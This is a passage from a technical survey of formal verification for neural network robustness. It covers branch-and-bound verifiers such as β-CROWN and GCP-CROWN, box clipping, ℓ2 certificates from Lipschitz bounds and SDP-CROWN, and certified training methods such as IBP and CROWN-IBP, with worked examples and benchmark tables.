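| α-CROWN bounds, no β | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| β-CROWN | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |
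| GCP-CROWN | 4.1 s (0%) | 3.0 s (0%) | 3.9 s (0%) |

The averages count a timeout as 3,600 seconds, so three timeouts account for 108 of β-CROWN's 118 seconds on Base, and two account for 72 of its 78 seconds on Wide. On the problems it finished, β-CROWN averaged about 10 seconds on Base and 6 on Wide. Most of the improvement from cuts therefore comes from a few hard problems that splitting alone could not finish within an hour.

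The harder oval21 benchmark has 30 properties. Attacks refute three of them, so at most 27 can hold. GCP-CROWN verified 23 according to the paper's table (22 according to its text), and the best tools in the 2021 competition verified 11.

These methods can also certify more images than semidefinite relaxations, in far less time. For one CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images, with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a semidefinite verifier certified 32.8% of images and took more than 25 hours per image. β-CROWN certified 46.5% at 32 seconds per image, and GCP-CROWN certified 48.5% at 58 seconds. Attacks failed on 65% of the images, so GCP-CROWN left about a sixth of all images undecided.

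### Clipping with one constraint

β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN usually keep the hidden neurons' bounds from the start of the search, because recomputing them for every case takes too long.

*Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou and colleagues, updates them by reusing the linear functions from the first backward pass. To improve a lower bound aᵀx + c, the verifier minimises it over the part of the box that satisfies a new constraint gᵀx + h ≤ 0. For a box with centre x̂ and radii ε_j, the answer is the maximum over β ≥ 0 of

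D(β) = (a + βg)ᵀx̂ + c + βh − Σ ε_j|a_j + βg_j|.

This is a concave, piecewise linear function of β. Its slope changes only at the breakpoints β = −a_j/g_j, where it falls by 2ε_j|g_j|. The program sorts the breakpoints and moves through them until the slope is no longer positive. Sorting n breakpoints takes O(n log n) steps, and the result is exact, with no step size to choose.

In network A's off case, D(β) = 1.2 − |2β − 1| − |β + 0.5|, as before. Its only positive breakpoint is β = ½, where the slope falls from 1 to −3, so the maximum is there.

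As an anonymous reviewer pointed out, the problem is the same as the continuous knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited size with fractions of items, taking those with the most value for their size first. Suppose we want to minimise −x₁ − 3x₂ − 4x₃ over the box from −1 to 1, subject to x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ ≤ 0. Without the constraint, the minimum is −8 at (1, 1, 1), where the left side of the constraint is 4. We have to lower some coordinates to bring the left side down to 0. Each unit we take off the left side raises the objective by 1 if we lower x₁, by 2 if we lower x₃ and by 3 if we lower x₂.

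It is best to change x₁ first, because it has the lowest rate of increase in the objective per unit taken off the left side. Lowering x₁ from 1 to −1 takes 2 off the left side and adds 2 to the objective. Lowering x₃ from 1 to 0 takes off the remaining 2 and adds 4. The constrained minimum is therefore −2, at (−1, 1, 0). The rates for the three variables are 1, 2 and 3, which are the breakpoints of D. The best multiplier is 2, the rate for x₃, which was changed last.

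With several constraints, the verifier tunes one multiplier at a time by this method and holds the others fixed. This coordinate ascent can stop before reaching the maximum, because a concave function with kinks may have other points where no change to a single variable increases it. The result is still sound because all the multipliers are zero or positive.

Zhou and colleagues compared this coordinate ascent procedure with Gurobi, a commercial linear-programming solver, inside the same branch-and-bound search. A round took 2.47 seconds with Gurobi, even when it was capped at 10 iterations, and 0.0028 seconds with coordinate ascent. The bounds had similar mean errors, 0.0007 for Gurobi and 0.00085 for coordinate ascent. Part of the speed-up of about 880 times comes from the graphics card, which processes many neurons and cases in parallel.

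### Shrinking the box

Complete clipping solves a separate problem for each neuron, which still takes considerable time, so the verifier uses it only for the neurons likely to matter most. For the others it uses relaxed clipping, which shrinks the box once and then recomputes all the bounds over the smaller box with the dual-norm formula.

In network A's off case, 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ is at least −1, so the range of x₁ shrinks to [−1, 0.5], while x₂ keeps its full range. Over this box the margin −x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2 is at least 0.2, so relaxed clipping is enough for this case. In the on case, x₁ must be at least −0.5, which raises the bound only from −1.3 to −0.8. The smaller box still contains the point (−0.5, −1), where the neuron is off. Complete clipping excludes this point and raises the bound to 0.2.

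Constraints can also come from a failed attempt at certification. For network C, the first lower bound on the margin was 1.5 − x₁ + x₂. The margin is positive wherever this bound is, so any counterexample must satisfy x₂ ≤ x₁ − 1.5. Clipping the box with this constraint leaves x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and −0.5, a sixteenth of the original area. In the smaller box, 2x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the neuron is always on and the margin is at least 0.5, which certifies the prediction without a split or a cut.

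Each rival class needs its own clipped box. In a counterexample, only one rival has to outscore the correct class, so applying all the rivals' constraints to a single box could remove the counterexample. The paper is imprecise in saying that all the constraints can be used together for properties joined by "and", because this is safe only if a counterexample must violate every condition at once.

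Splitting a neuron in a deeper layer also constrains the input. In the case where the neuron is on, its linear upper bound must be at least zero at every input. This constraint keeps every input in the case but may also admit some from outside it.

The next table gives the number of cases, in millions, and the total time for three benchmarks that the verifier solves by splitting the input. Relaxed clipping here means clipping after each split.

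| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 7.15, 281 s | 2.56, 150 s | 1.53, 169 s |
| lsnc (stability of controllers) | 142.3, 115 s | 66.4, 98 s | 5.3, 84 s |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 4.44, 1,581 s | 2.30, 1,166 s | 2.14, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the cases on lsnc but reduced the running time by only 27%, because each case took longer. On nn4sys it halved the number of cases but took 80% more time than no clipping. Relaxed clipping saved time on all three benchmarks. The number of verified properties rose from 138 to 139 on acasxu and stayed the same on the other two.

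Complete clipping helped more on harder control problems, in which the verifier had to prove stability over a large region. On one quadrotor model, the verifier failed to finish in three days without clipping. It took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. For a larger region, the verifier finished within the time limit only with complete clipping, after 29 hours and 1.5 billion cases.

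On image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons, the gain is a larger number of verified properties. The table below includes BICCOS, a later method that infers cuts from the branch-and-bound search. The last column gives the number of properties that attacks failed to refute.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Not refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
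| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Clipping helps both with and without the extra cuts, so the two techniques supply partly different information. On the CIFAR-100 networks, 37 properties remain undecided even when both are used. All these tests use boxes, and splitting is much less effective under ℓ2.

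### One perturbation for several inputs

The same multipliers can handle an adversary who has to add one perturbation δ to several inputs at once, such as a fixed pattern on a camera lens. Suppose bound propagation gives m_i(x_i + δ) ≥ L_iᵀδ + c_i for each input x_i, where L_i is a vector of coefficients. If δ changes every prediction, all these linear functions are zero or negative at δ, and so is any weighted sum of them with weights λ_i ≥ 0. The smallest value of the weighted sum over the ball is

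Σ λ_ic_i − ε‖Σ λ_iL_i‖_q.

If this is positive for some choice of weights, no single perturbation can change all the predictions.

For example, take L₁ = (3, −1), L₂ = (−2, 2), c₁ = c₂ = 1 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5. Each input alone has the bound 1 − 0.5 · 4 = −1, so neither can be certified. With both weights equal to ½, the combined coefficients are (0.5, 0.5) and the bound rises to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because perturbations that lower the first margin mostly raise the second. As with the scores of two classes, the verifier must combine the vectors before taking the norm. The certificate rules out a perturbation that changes both predictions, but a perturbation may still change one of them.

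### Which verifiers lead

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, count eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won that year and again in 2026, when Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools. The first five places in 2026 were:

| Place | Verifier | Developed at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and others |
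| 2 | Vibecheck | Stony Brook University |
| 3 | PyRAT | Université Paris-Saclay and CEA-List |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | George Mason University |
| 5 | NNV | Vanderbilt University |

The top eight tools all ran on the machine with a 24-gigabyte graphics card, although teams could choose one with 64 processor cores instead. Tools get no bonus for speed. A tool's score on each benchmark is its points divided by the best tool's points, and all benchmarks count equally. A tool that ranks high therefore solves many kinds of problem within the time limits, but it may not be the best choice for a particular network.

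The ranking also compares whole programs, so we can't tell from it how much any one technique contributes. The α,β-CROWN team lists β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS among its methods, along with a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. The team's description doesn't mention Clip-and-Verify, which Zhou and colleagues say is part of the same verifier.

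## Why Euclidean perturbations need different bounds

Under an ℓ2 ball, the dual norm gives the exact minimum of a linear bound, just as it does under an ℓ∞ ball, but the certificates are often far worse. Chiu and colleagues ran α-CROWN on ConvLarge, a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, and allowed ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 8/255. It certified 2.5% of 200 test images, although attacks left 72.5% correctly classified. Splitting neurons raised the share certified to 5%, and cutting planes raised it to 6%. A far simpler method, which multiplies one number per layer, certified 47.5%.

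The linear bound is too low because the verifier builds it for a much larger set than the ball, not because of the inner minimisation.

### The box around the ball

Take 100 neurons that receive the inputs directly, and minimise

−Σ ReLU(x_i) over ‖x‖₂ ≤ 1.

The adversary does best by spreading its budget evenly. Each x_i is then 0.1, and the true minimum is −10.

Each input ranges from −1 to 1, so every neuron is unstable, and these pre-activation bounds are exact. The output weights are all negative, so the verifier uses the upper line ½(x_i + 1) for every neuron and has no slope to tune. This gives the linear lower bound −½Σx_i − 50. Its coefficient vector has ℓ2 norm 5, so its minimum over the ball is −5 − 50 = −55. The minimiser is again the point where every x_i equals 0.1, and there each neuron outputs 0.1 while the upper line gives 0.55.

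The linear bound has to hold on the whole box from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, and it touches the true function at every corner of that box. At the corner (1, …, 1), both equal −100, but this corner is √100 = 10 units from the centre, far from every point in the Euclidean ball. Under an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, the corner is an allowed input and −100 is the true minimum, which the same linear bound gives exactly.

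With n neurons, the exact value is −√n and the box-based bound is −(√n + n)/2. The bound's constant term is √n times as large as necessary. For an ellipsoid with semiaxes d along the coordinate axes, Chiu and colleagues give the corresponding factor as ‖d‖₂/‖d‖_∞, which is √n when all semiaxes are equal and close to 1 when one is much larger than the rest.

Splitting neurons is a poor remedy. Suppose the margin is 20 − Σ ReLU(x_i), summed over 100 neurons, which is at least 10 on the ball, while the linear bound gives −35. If r neurons remain unsplit and all the others are off, the bound is 20 − r/2 − √r/2, which is positive only when r ≤ 34. Cases with some neurons on need at least as many splits. Every branch must therefore split at least 66 neurons, giving at least 2^66 (about 7 × 10^19) cases. The β multipliers don't help, since a positive β only increases the norm of the coefficient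 vector.

### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

The method that certified 47.5% of the images uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance ε never changes the output by more than Lε. A matrix W can lengthen a vector by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖₂, which is its largest singular value. Applying ReLU to two vectors never moves them further apart. For a network with hidden layers W₁, …, W_L and last row v, the margin over the ball is therefore at least

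m(x₀) − ε‖v‖₂‖W_L‖₂ ⋯ ‖W₁‖₂.

Without hidden layers, this bound is the dual-norm formula for a linear classifier. In the example with 100 neurons, the function is 0 at the centre and v has length 10, so the bound is −10, which is exact. The spectral norms account for the total length of the perturbation, which all the neurons share, while the box allows each neuron the full length separately.

However, the Lipschitz bound does not use the signs of the output weights or the fact that a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The minimum of +Σ ReLU(x_i) over the same ball is 0, which bound propagation finds with all slopes at zero, but the Lipschitz bound is still −10.

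The product of the layers' norms can also be much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. If W₁ multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and W₂ multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, the stretches cancel and the true constant is 1, but the product of the norms is 100. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard, which is why the product remains in use.

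Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, state the certificate for general norms. If L bounds the change in the whole vector of scores, measured in the ℓp norm, then the prediction can't change within a radius of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (2^(1/q) L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The factor 2^(1/q), which is √2 for ℓ2, is the dual norm of the vector (1, −1) that subtracts one score from the other. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) likewise derives such a radius from Hölder's inequality. Once the Lipschitz constant L is known, computing the certificate takes a single forward pass and gives a radius directly, instead of testing a radius chosen in advance.

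Such certificates work best for networks designed around them. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve length, so each factor in the product is 1. Its models, trained on ImageNet, have one to two billion parameters, whereas ConvLarge has 2.5 million. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the two leading approaches to certified ℓ2 robustness. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input by majority vote, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. Neither approach gives a deterministic certificate for an ordinary network that has already been trained.

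### A better constant term

SDP-CROWN, which Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the slopes of the linear bound and recomputes its constant term for the ball. Let z be the inputs to a layer of ReLUs, known to satisfy ‖z − ẑ‖₂ ≤ ρ, and let c be the weights on their outputs. For any slopes g and any λ > 0, the theorem states that

cᵀReLU(z) ≥ gᵀz + h(g, λ) for every z in the ball,

where

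h(g, λ) = −½ [λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖₂²) + ‖φ‖₂²/λ],

φ_i = min(c_i − g_i − λẑ_i, g_i + λẑ_i, 0).

The proof can use a multiplier for the ball, as in the earlier problem of an ℓ2 ball cut by the pixel range. A valid constant term is the minimum, over all z, of

cᵀReLU(z) − gᵀz + (λ/2)(‖z − ẑ‖₂² − ρ²).

That minimum can be computed separately for each coordinate. If z_i = t ≥ 0, coordinate i contributes (c_i − g_i − λẑ_i)t + (λ/2)t². If z_i = −t, it contributes (g_i + λẑ_i)t + (λ/2)t². For t ≥ 0, the minimum of at + (λ/2)t² is −a²/(2λ) if a is negative and 0 otherwise. The smaller of the two minima is therefore −φ_i²/(2λ). Summing over the coordinates and adding the constant (λ/2)(‖ẑ‖₂² − ρ²) gives h.

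Chiu and colleagues derive the same formula from a semidefinite relaxation. They write z as u − v, with non-negative u and v whose products u_iv_i are zero, relax the squares to matrix constraints and solve most of the dual analytically. The result needs one multiplier per layer instead of a full matrix.

For the 100 neurons, c_i = −1, g_i = −½, ẑ = 0 and ρ = 1. Every φ_i is −½, so ‖φ‖₂² = 25. With λ = 5, the constant term is −½(5 + 5) = −5, and the bound is −5 − 5 = −10, which is the true minimum. Other values of λ give looser but still sound bounds, such as −5 − 13 = −18 at λ = 1.

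If the ball has its centre at zero, the best λ gives

h = −ρ‖min(c − g, g, 0)‖₂,

and Chiu and colleagues prove that no higher constant is valid for the same slopes. The box-based constant is −ρ‖min(g, 0)‖₁. An ℓ1 norm is at most √n times the ℓ2 norm of the same vector, so the improvement in the constant term is at most a factor of √n, which the example attains. SDP-CROWN also handles the opposite sign. For +Σ ReLU(x_i) with slopes of zero, φ is zero and the bound approaches the true minimum of 0 as λ shrinks.

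In a deep network, each hidden layer needs its own ball, centred on the layer's pre-activation vector at x₀, with radius ε times the product of the spectral norms up to that layer. The backward pass then runs as before with the new constant terms, and gradient ascent tunes λ and α together. The paper's printed formula for the centre applies the product of the weight matrices to x₀ but leaves out the ReLUs, so the ball can exclude the layer's true values. For example, if x₀ = −5, ε = 1 and two successive layers both have weight 1, the second pre-activation is always 0, but the printed ball runs from −6 to −4.

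The paper's worked example is a small network that computes −|x₁ − x₂| on the ball of radius 1 around (1, 1). Bound propagation gives a lower bound of −2, and SDP-CROWN gives −√2, the true minimum. Much of this gap comes from using interval propagation to bound the hidden neurons. An ordinary backward pass gives their exact range, from −√2 to √2, and with that range the box-based bound is also −√2. The example with 100 neurons is a better illustration because its pre-activation bounds are exact from the start.

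### Results on ConvLarge

The table gives the results for ConvLarge at an ℓ2 radius of 8/255. The limit for branch and bound was 300 seconds per image.

| Method | Verified accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s |
| β-CROWN | 5% | 289 s |
| GCP-CROWN | 6% | 286 s |
| Product of layer Lipschitz constants | 47.5% | 1.2 s for the whole network |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s |
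| Upper limit from attacks | 72.5% | |

A tighter estimate of the Lipschitz constant would probably not have closed the gap between the product and SDP-CROWN. On the smaller networks where Chiu and colleagues could compute a tighter estimate by semidefinite programming, it raised verified accuracy by at most two percentage points over the product and took up to 1.9 hours to compute. Bound propagation uses information about which neurons are on or off near a given image, which a single constant for the whole input space leaves out.

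SDP-CROWN did not certify the most images on every network. On the smallest, an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, it certified 32.5% of images at radius 1, while GCP-CROWN certified 41%. A full semidefinite verifier certified 53%, one percentage point below the upper bound set by attacks, but it took 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for all the other networks.

The comparison also favours methods that rely on spectral norms, because Chiu and colleagues retrained every network to keep the product of these norms small. This retraining reduces accuracy considerably. One of their MNIST networks has a norm product of 1.14 and classifies 87.5% of unperturbed images correctly, while a network with the same layers and ordinary training has a product of 1,132 and classifies 98.5% correctly.

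### Two kinds of looseness

In a 2026 follow-up paper, Chiu and colleagues address networks without this regularisation. They attribute the remaining looseness to geometric loss, which comes from enclosing a layer's possible pre-activations in a larger set, and functional loss, which comes from restricting the linear bounds the verifier can use over that set.

Geometric loss arises because a weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. For example, let the first layer have the pre-activations

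z₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and z₂ = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂.

The layer maps the unit disc to an ellipse with semiaxes 1.618 and 0.618. The smallest disc around this ellipse has radius 1.618, which is 2.6 times too wide in the narrow direction. The 2025 paper illustrates the same layer with a radius of 1.5302, which is too small to be sound because z₂ alone reaches 1.581. An ellipse aligned with the coordinate axes fits better, but the one from the paper's formula still has 62% more area than the true ellipse. The mismatch grows with the ratio of the layer's largest to its smallest singular value.

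The bound from h can be looser than the usual one even for a single neuron. If z lies between −0.5 and 1.5, a ball of radius 1 around 0.5, the true minimum of −ReLU(z) is −1.5. The usual upper line on ReLU gives slope g = −0.75 and constant −0.375, and the resulting bound is exact. With the same slope, the best constant from h is −0.4375, which lowers the bound to −1.5625. The optimality guarantee does not apply here because the ball is not centred at zero. With g = −0.5 and λ = 0.5, h is −0.75 and the bound is again −1.5. The original SDP-CROWN can't make this change because it takes its slopes from α-CROWN.

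### Keeping the tilted ellipsoid

Affine-image SDP-CROWN, the method of the 2026 paper, tunes the slopes g freely and describes the pre-activations as the image of the previous layer's ellipsoid under the actual weight matrix W. Each neuron gets its own multiplier λ_j. The proof above then needs a number σ such that

Σ λ_j(z_j − ẑ_j)² ≤ σ for every z in the image.

The constant term becomes

h = −½ [σ + Σ (φ_j²/λ_j − λ_jẑ_j²)],

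where φ_j is as before, with λ_j in place of λ. The full theorem adds multipliers for the interval bounds and for an ellipsoid aligned with the axes.

The smallest σ that the ellipsoid guarantees is the largest eigenvalue of M = DWᵀΛWD, where D is the diagonal matrix of the previous ellipsoid's semiaxes and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. Imposing this condition directly would require solving a large, dense semidefinite program at every step. The original method replaced the eigenvalue with ‖WD‖₂² times the largest λ_j, which is fast to compute but treats all neurons as if they had the largest multiplier.

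The new method uses Gershgorin's theorem instead. It states that no eigenvalue of M exceeds the largest of the row sums

M_ii + Σ |M_ij| l_j/l_i (summed over j ≠ i),

for any positive scaling factors l. The verifier takes the largest row sum, or zero if that is higher, as σ. Every choice of l is sound, so gradient ascent can tune the factors along with everything else. Chiu and colleagues call this condition scaled diagonal dominance, and it is tight when the entries away from the diagonal are small.

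In the two-neuron layer with λ = (1, 1) and D the identity, M has rows (2.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and its largest eigenvalue is 2.618. With equal scaling factors, the absolute row sums are 3 and 1, so σ is 3. With l₂/l₁ = 0.236, both scaled row sums are 2.618, so the result is exact. If λ = (1, 0), only the first neuron matters, and the row sums give the exact value, 0.5, but the original substitute still gives 2.618.

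Convolutional layers suit this approach because two of their inputs interact in M only if some filter position covers both. With 4 × 4 filters, each input position interacts only with others in a 7 × 7 neighbourhood, and the program can skip the rest of the matrix. When the verifier splits neurons, it keeps the affine-image multipliers from the original problem, so it computes this term only once.

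### Results without Lipschitz regularisation

On ConvLarge, the new method certified 66.5% of images, and 70.5% with branch and bound. The original method certified 63.5%, and attacks put the upper limit at 72.5%. On the regularised networks, Chiu and colleagues used the original method's balls rather than the tilted ellipsoid, because the balls are already nearly tight. The improvement therefore probably comes mainly from the free slopes.

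The other five networks in the table have no Lipschitz regularisation, and the new method applies the affine-image constraint to their first layer. Each column after the radius gives a share of test images.

| Network | ℓ2 radius | Attack limit | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% | 63.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
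| CNN-small, MNIST, ordinary training | 0.15 | 98% | 3% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
| CNN-small, MNIST, trained on attacked images | 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CNN-small, CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CNN-A-Adv, CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |
| CNN-A-Adv4, CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 53% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

The product of layer norms certified nothing on these five networks. For CNN-A-Adv the product is 632, so at a radius of 32/255 it could certify only margins of around 80 or more. The original SDP-CROWN also did badly on CNN-A-Adv, reaching 9%, while BICCOS reached 13.5% with branching and cuts.

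For the MNIST network trained on attacked images, the new method certified 96.5% of images at radius 0.25. The regularised network with the same layers classifies only 87.5% correctly, even without any perturbation. With a verifier this tight, developers may no longer have to give up so much accuracy to obtain an ℓ2 certificate.

Certification takes longer without regularisation. The new method took 25 seconds per image on CNN-A-Adv, or 49 with branching. On a regularised network with the same layers, it took 2.9 seconds, or 8.7 with branching. Even with branching, 14.5% of the images on CNN-A-Adv are neither certified nor successfully attacked, and some of them may have counterexamples that the attack missed.

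All the networks in these tests classify small images, and the largest has about 65,000 neurons. The method supports only ReLU activations. The CIFAR-10 radii are also small. If pixel values span a range of 1, an ℓ2 perturbation of length 8/255 can change one colour value by eight brightness steps, or all 3,072 values by only a seventh of a step each.

### Perturbations in latent spaces

Many changes to an image that matter in practice, such as a different pose or different lighting, alter most pixels by large amounts, so they lie outside any small ball in pixel space. A generative network can describe these changes more compactly because it turns a short vector, the latent code, into an image. A small change to the code can change the pose or lighting while the image remains realistic.

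To certify robustness against such changes, a verifier places the generative network G in front of the classifier and treats the two as one network. The perturbation set is then a ball around the latent code. Chiu and colleagues regard Euclidean distance as the natural measure in the latent space. Designers often train generative networks so that the codes follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction, so no coordinate axis is special. But an ℓ∞ ball in n latent dimensions would allow changes √n times longer towards its corners than along the axes.

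The certificate covers only images that G can produce, so its usefulness depends on how well G represents real variation. The combined network is also deeper than the classifier alone, and its Lipschitz constant may be large unless its designers trained it to keep the constant small. The experiments in both papers perturb pixels, so they do not show how well either method works on latent codes.

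## Training with the certified bound as the loss

The verifiers described so far take the network's weights as given, and many networks are hard to certify even though attacks on them fail. Developers can instead train the weights to make the certified bound large. For linear models, this requires no inner search, because the dual norm gives the worst-case loss exactly.

### Linear models

Take two classes, a linear margin m(x) = wᵀx + b for the correct class, and a loss φ(m) that falls as the margin rises, such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)). The perturbation that maximises the loss is the one that minimises the margin, so

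max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of φ(m(x₀ + δ)) = φ(m(x₀) − ε‖w‖_q).

Averaging the right-hand side over the training data gives a loss that no longer contains a perturbation variable. If φ is convex, as the logistic loss is, the average is also convex in w and b, so every local minimum is global.

This resembles ordinary regularisation, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖_q to the average loss, but here the norm is inside the loss. The table uses the earlier weights w = (3, −1, 0.5) and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, so ε‖w‖₁ = 0.45.

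| Margin at x₀ | Logistic loss | Worst-case loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 0.4 | 0.513 | 0.718 | 0.205 |
| −5 | 5.007 | 5.454 | 0.448 |

A norm penalty would add 0.45 in all three rows, whereas the worst-case loss adds almost nothing for a point far on the correct side of the boundary. If every training point has a positive worst-case margin, doubling w and b doubles all these margins, and continued scaling drives the loss to zero. Training therefore needs a boundary more than ε away from every point, but it does not need small weights. A norm penalty would stop the scaling because it grows with the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor derived an exact norm penalty for support vector machines by having all the training points share one disturbance budget. When each point has its own ball, the norm appears inside the loss instead.

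In regression the adversary can push a prediction in either direction, whichever enlarges the error. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that the worst-case squared error at a point is

(|y − wᵀx| + ε‖w‖_q)².

For ℓ∞ perturbations, training a linear regression with the certified bound as the loss is close to the Lasso, which adds an ℓ1 penalty to the squared error and sets many coefficients to zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the two methods gave almost indistinguishable coefficients over a range of settings.

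Worst-case training and ridge regression behave differently when a model has more parameters than data points. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, up to a threshold radius, worst-case training fits the data perfectly and picks the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. For a single data point with x = 1 and y = 1, and a weight w between 0 and 1, the worst-case error is (1 − (1 − ε)w)², which is smallest at w = 1 for every ε below 1. Ridge regression, which minimises (1 − w)² + λw², gives w = 1/(1 + λ), so it doesn't fit the point exactly for any positive λ. The difference arises because the absolute value in the worst-case error has a kink at a perfect fit, so a small radius doesn't move the solution away from it.

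Training can still be slow without the inner search. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) describes the optimisation as convex but still quite inefficient, and notes that it lacked the specialised solvers available for the Lasso.

### Training on attacks and training on bounds

A network's margin is not linear, so its worst-case loss has no such formula. Training has to use a substitute on one side of it:

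loss at an attacked input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from certified margins.

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value guarantees that the worst-case loss on the training data is also low. Adversarial training gives no such guarantee. It runs projected gradient descent at every training step and minimises the loss at the perturbations it finds, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

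*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports results for a seven-layer convolutional network trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The network classified 88.2% of unperturbed test images correctly and withstood a strong set of attacks on 73.3%. A branch-and-bound verifier, given up to ten minutes per image, certified 1.2% of the first 500 images at 2/255 and none at 8/255.

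Some networks trained on attacks are easier to certify. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, De Palma certified 17.4% of the first 500 images at radius 1/255 for one such network. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) lists the certified accuracy of comparable networks as approximately zero, but that figure is based on ten images.

### One training step

For a batch of labelled images, certified training proceeds as follows.

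1. Compute a lower bound b_i on the margin against every rival class i, using the current weights.
2. Put these bounds into the cross-entropy in place of the margins, which gives log(1 + Σ exp(−b_i)).
3. Differentiate the result with respect to the weights, through every operation that produced the bounds.
4. Take a gradient step that lowers the loss.

The cross-entropy rises when any margin falls, so step 2 gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With several rival classes, the bound can exceed that loss even when every b_i is exact, because different margins may reach their minima at different inputs.

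Network A from the earlier sections, with an ℓ∞ radius of 1, illustrates the effect of a gradient step. Its interval bound is −0.3, so with two classes the loss is log(1 + e^0.3) = 0.854. The second neuron has weights (−1, 0.5) and bias 2, so the lower end of its interval is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Raising this lower end raises the bound by the same amount, and the loss falls at a rate of 0.574 as the bound rises. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore moves each of the neuron's weights towards zero by 0.057 and raises its bias by 0.057. If everything else stays fixed, the bound rises to −0.13 and the loss falls to 0.759.

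Both weights shrink by the same amount although one is twice as large, so minimising an interval bound acts much like an ℓ1 penalty here. Similar shrinkage in every layer helps to explain why certified networks lose accuracy on unperturbed images. The network's first neuron gets no gradient because the lower end of its interval is −3, where the ReLU is flat.

Starting at the full radius makes training unstable, so practitioners usually raise the radius ε from zero over many passes through the data. They may also begin with the ordinary loss and gradually shift weight to the certified loss.

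After training, a separate verifier certifies the test images without using the training loss, so a loss that is not a valid bound cannot make the certificates false.

### From Wong and Kolter to CROWN-IBP

In 2018, Wong and Kolter trained networks on their dual bound by differentiating it with respect to the weights. When Salman and colleagues tested the small MNIST network trained this way for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, its verified accuracy was only 33.1%.

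Later in 2018, Gowal and colleagues replaced this bound with the faster interval propagation. Their method, usually called IBP, needed hundreds of passes through the data to raise ε safely. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened this phase by choosing initial weights that keep the intervals from growing too quickly between layers, and by normalising the inputs to each ReLU. Their version reached 93.1% verified accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.3, although it used a much larger network than the one Salman and colleagues tested.

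In 2020, Zhang and colleagues published CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with a backward pass. Training gradually shifts from these hybrid bounds to plain interval bounds. Xu and colleagues later made the method practical for datasets with many classes by bounding the loss directly, so the backward pass no longer needs separate coefficients for every class.

In the published CIFAR-10 results that Mao and colleagues collected, IBP and CROWN-IBP performed similarly. CROWN-IBP's tighter bound helped at a radius of 2/255 but hurt at 8/255. At 2/255, IBP had a standard accuracy (on unperturbed images) of 66.8% and a verified accuracy of 52.9%, while CROWN-IBP had 71.5% and 54.0%. At 8/255, IBP had 48.9% and 35.0%, while CROWN-IBP had 46.3% and 33.4%.

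### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) reports much better results from training with the looser bound. It compares five kinds of bound by training the same convolutional MNIST network with each, at radius 0.3. The tightness score in the table measures how much each method certifies across a range of radii on one ordinarily trained network, with higher scores for tighter bounds.

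| Bound used in training | Tightness score | Verified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals for unstable neurons, exact otherwise) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
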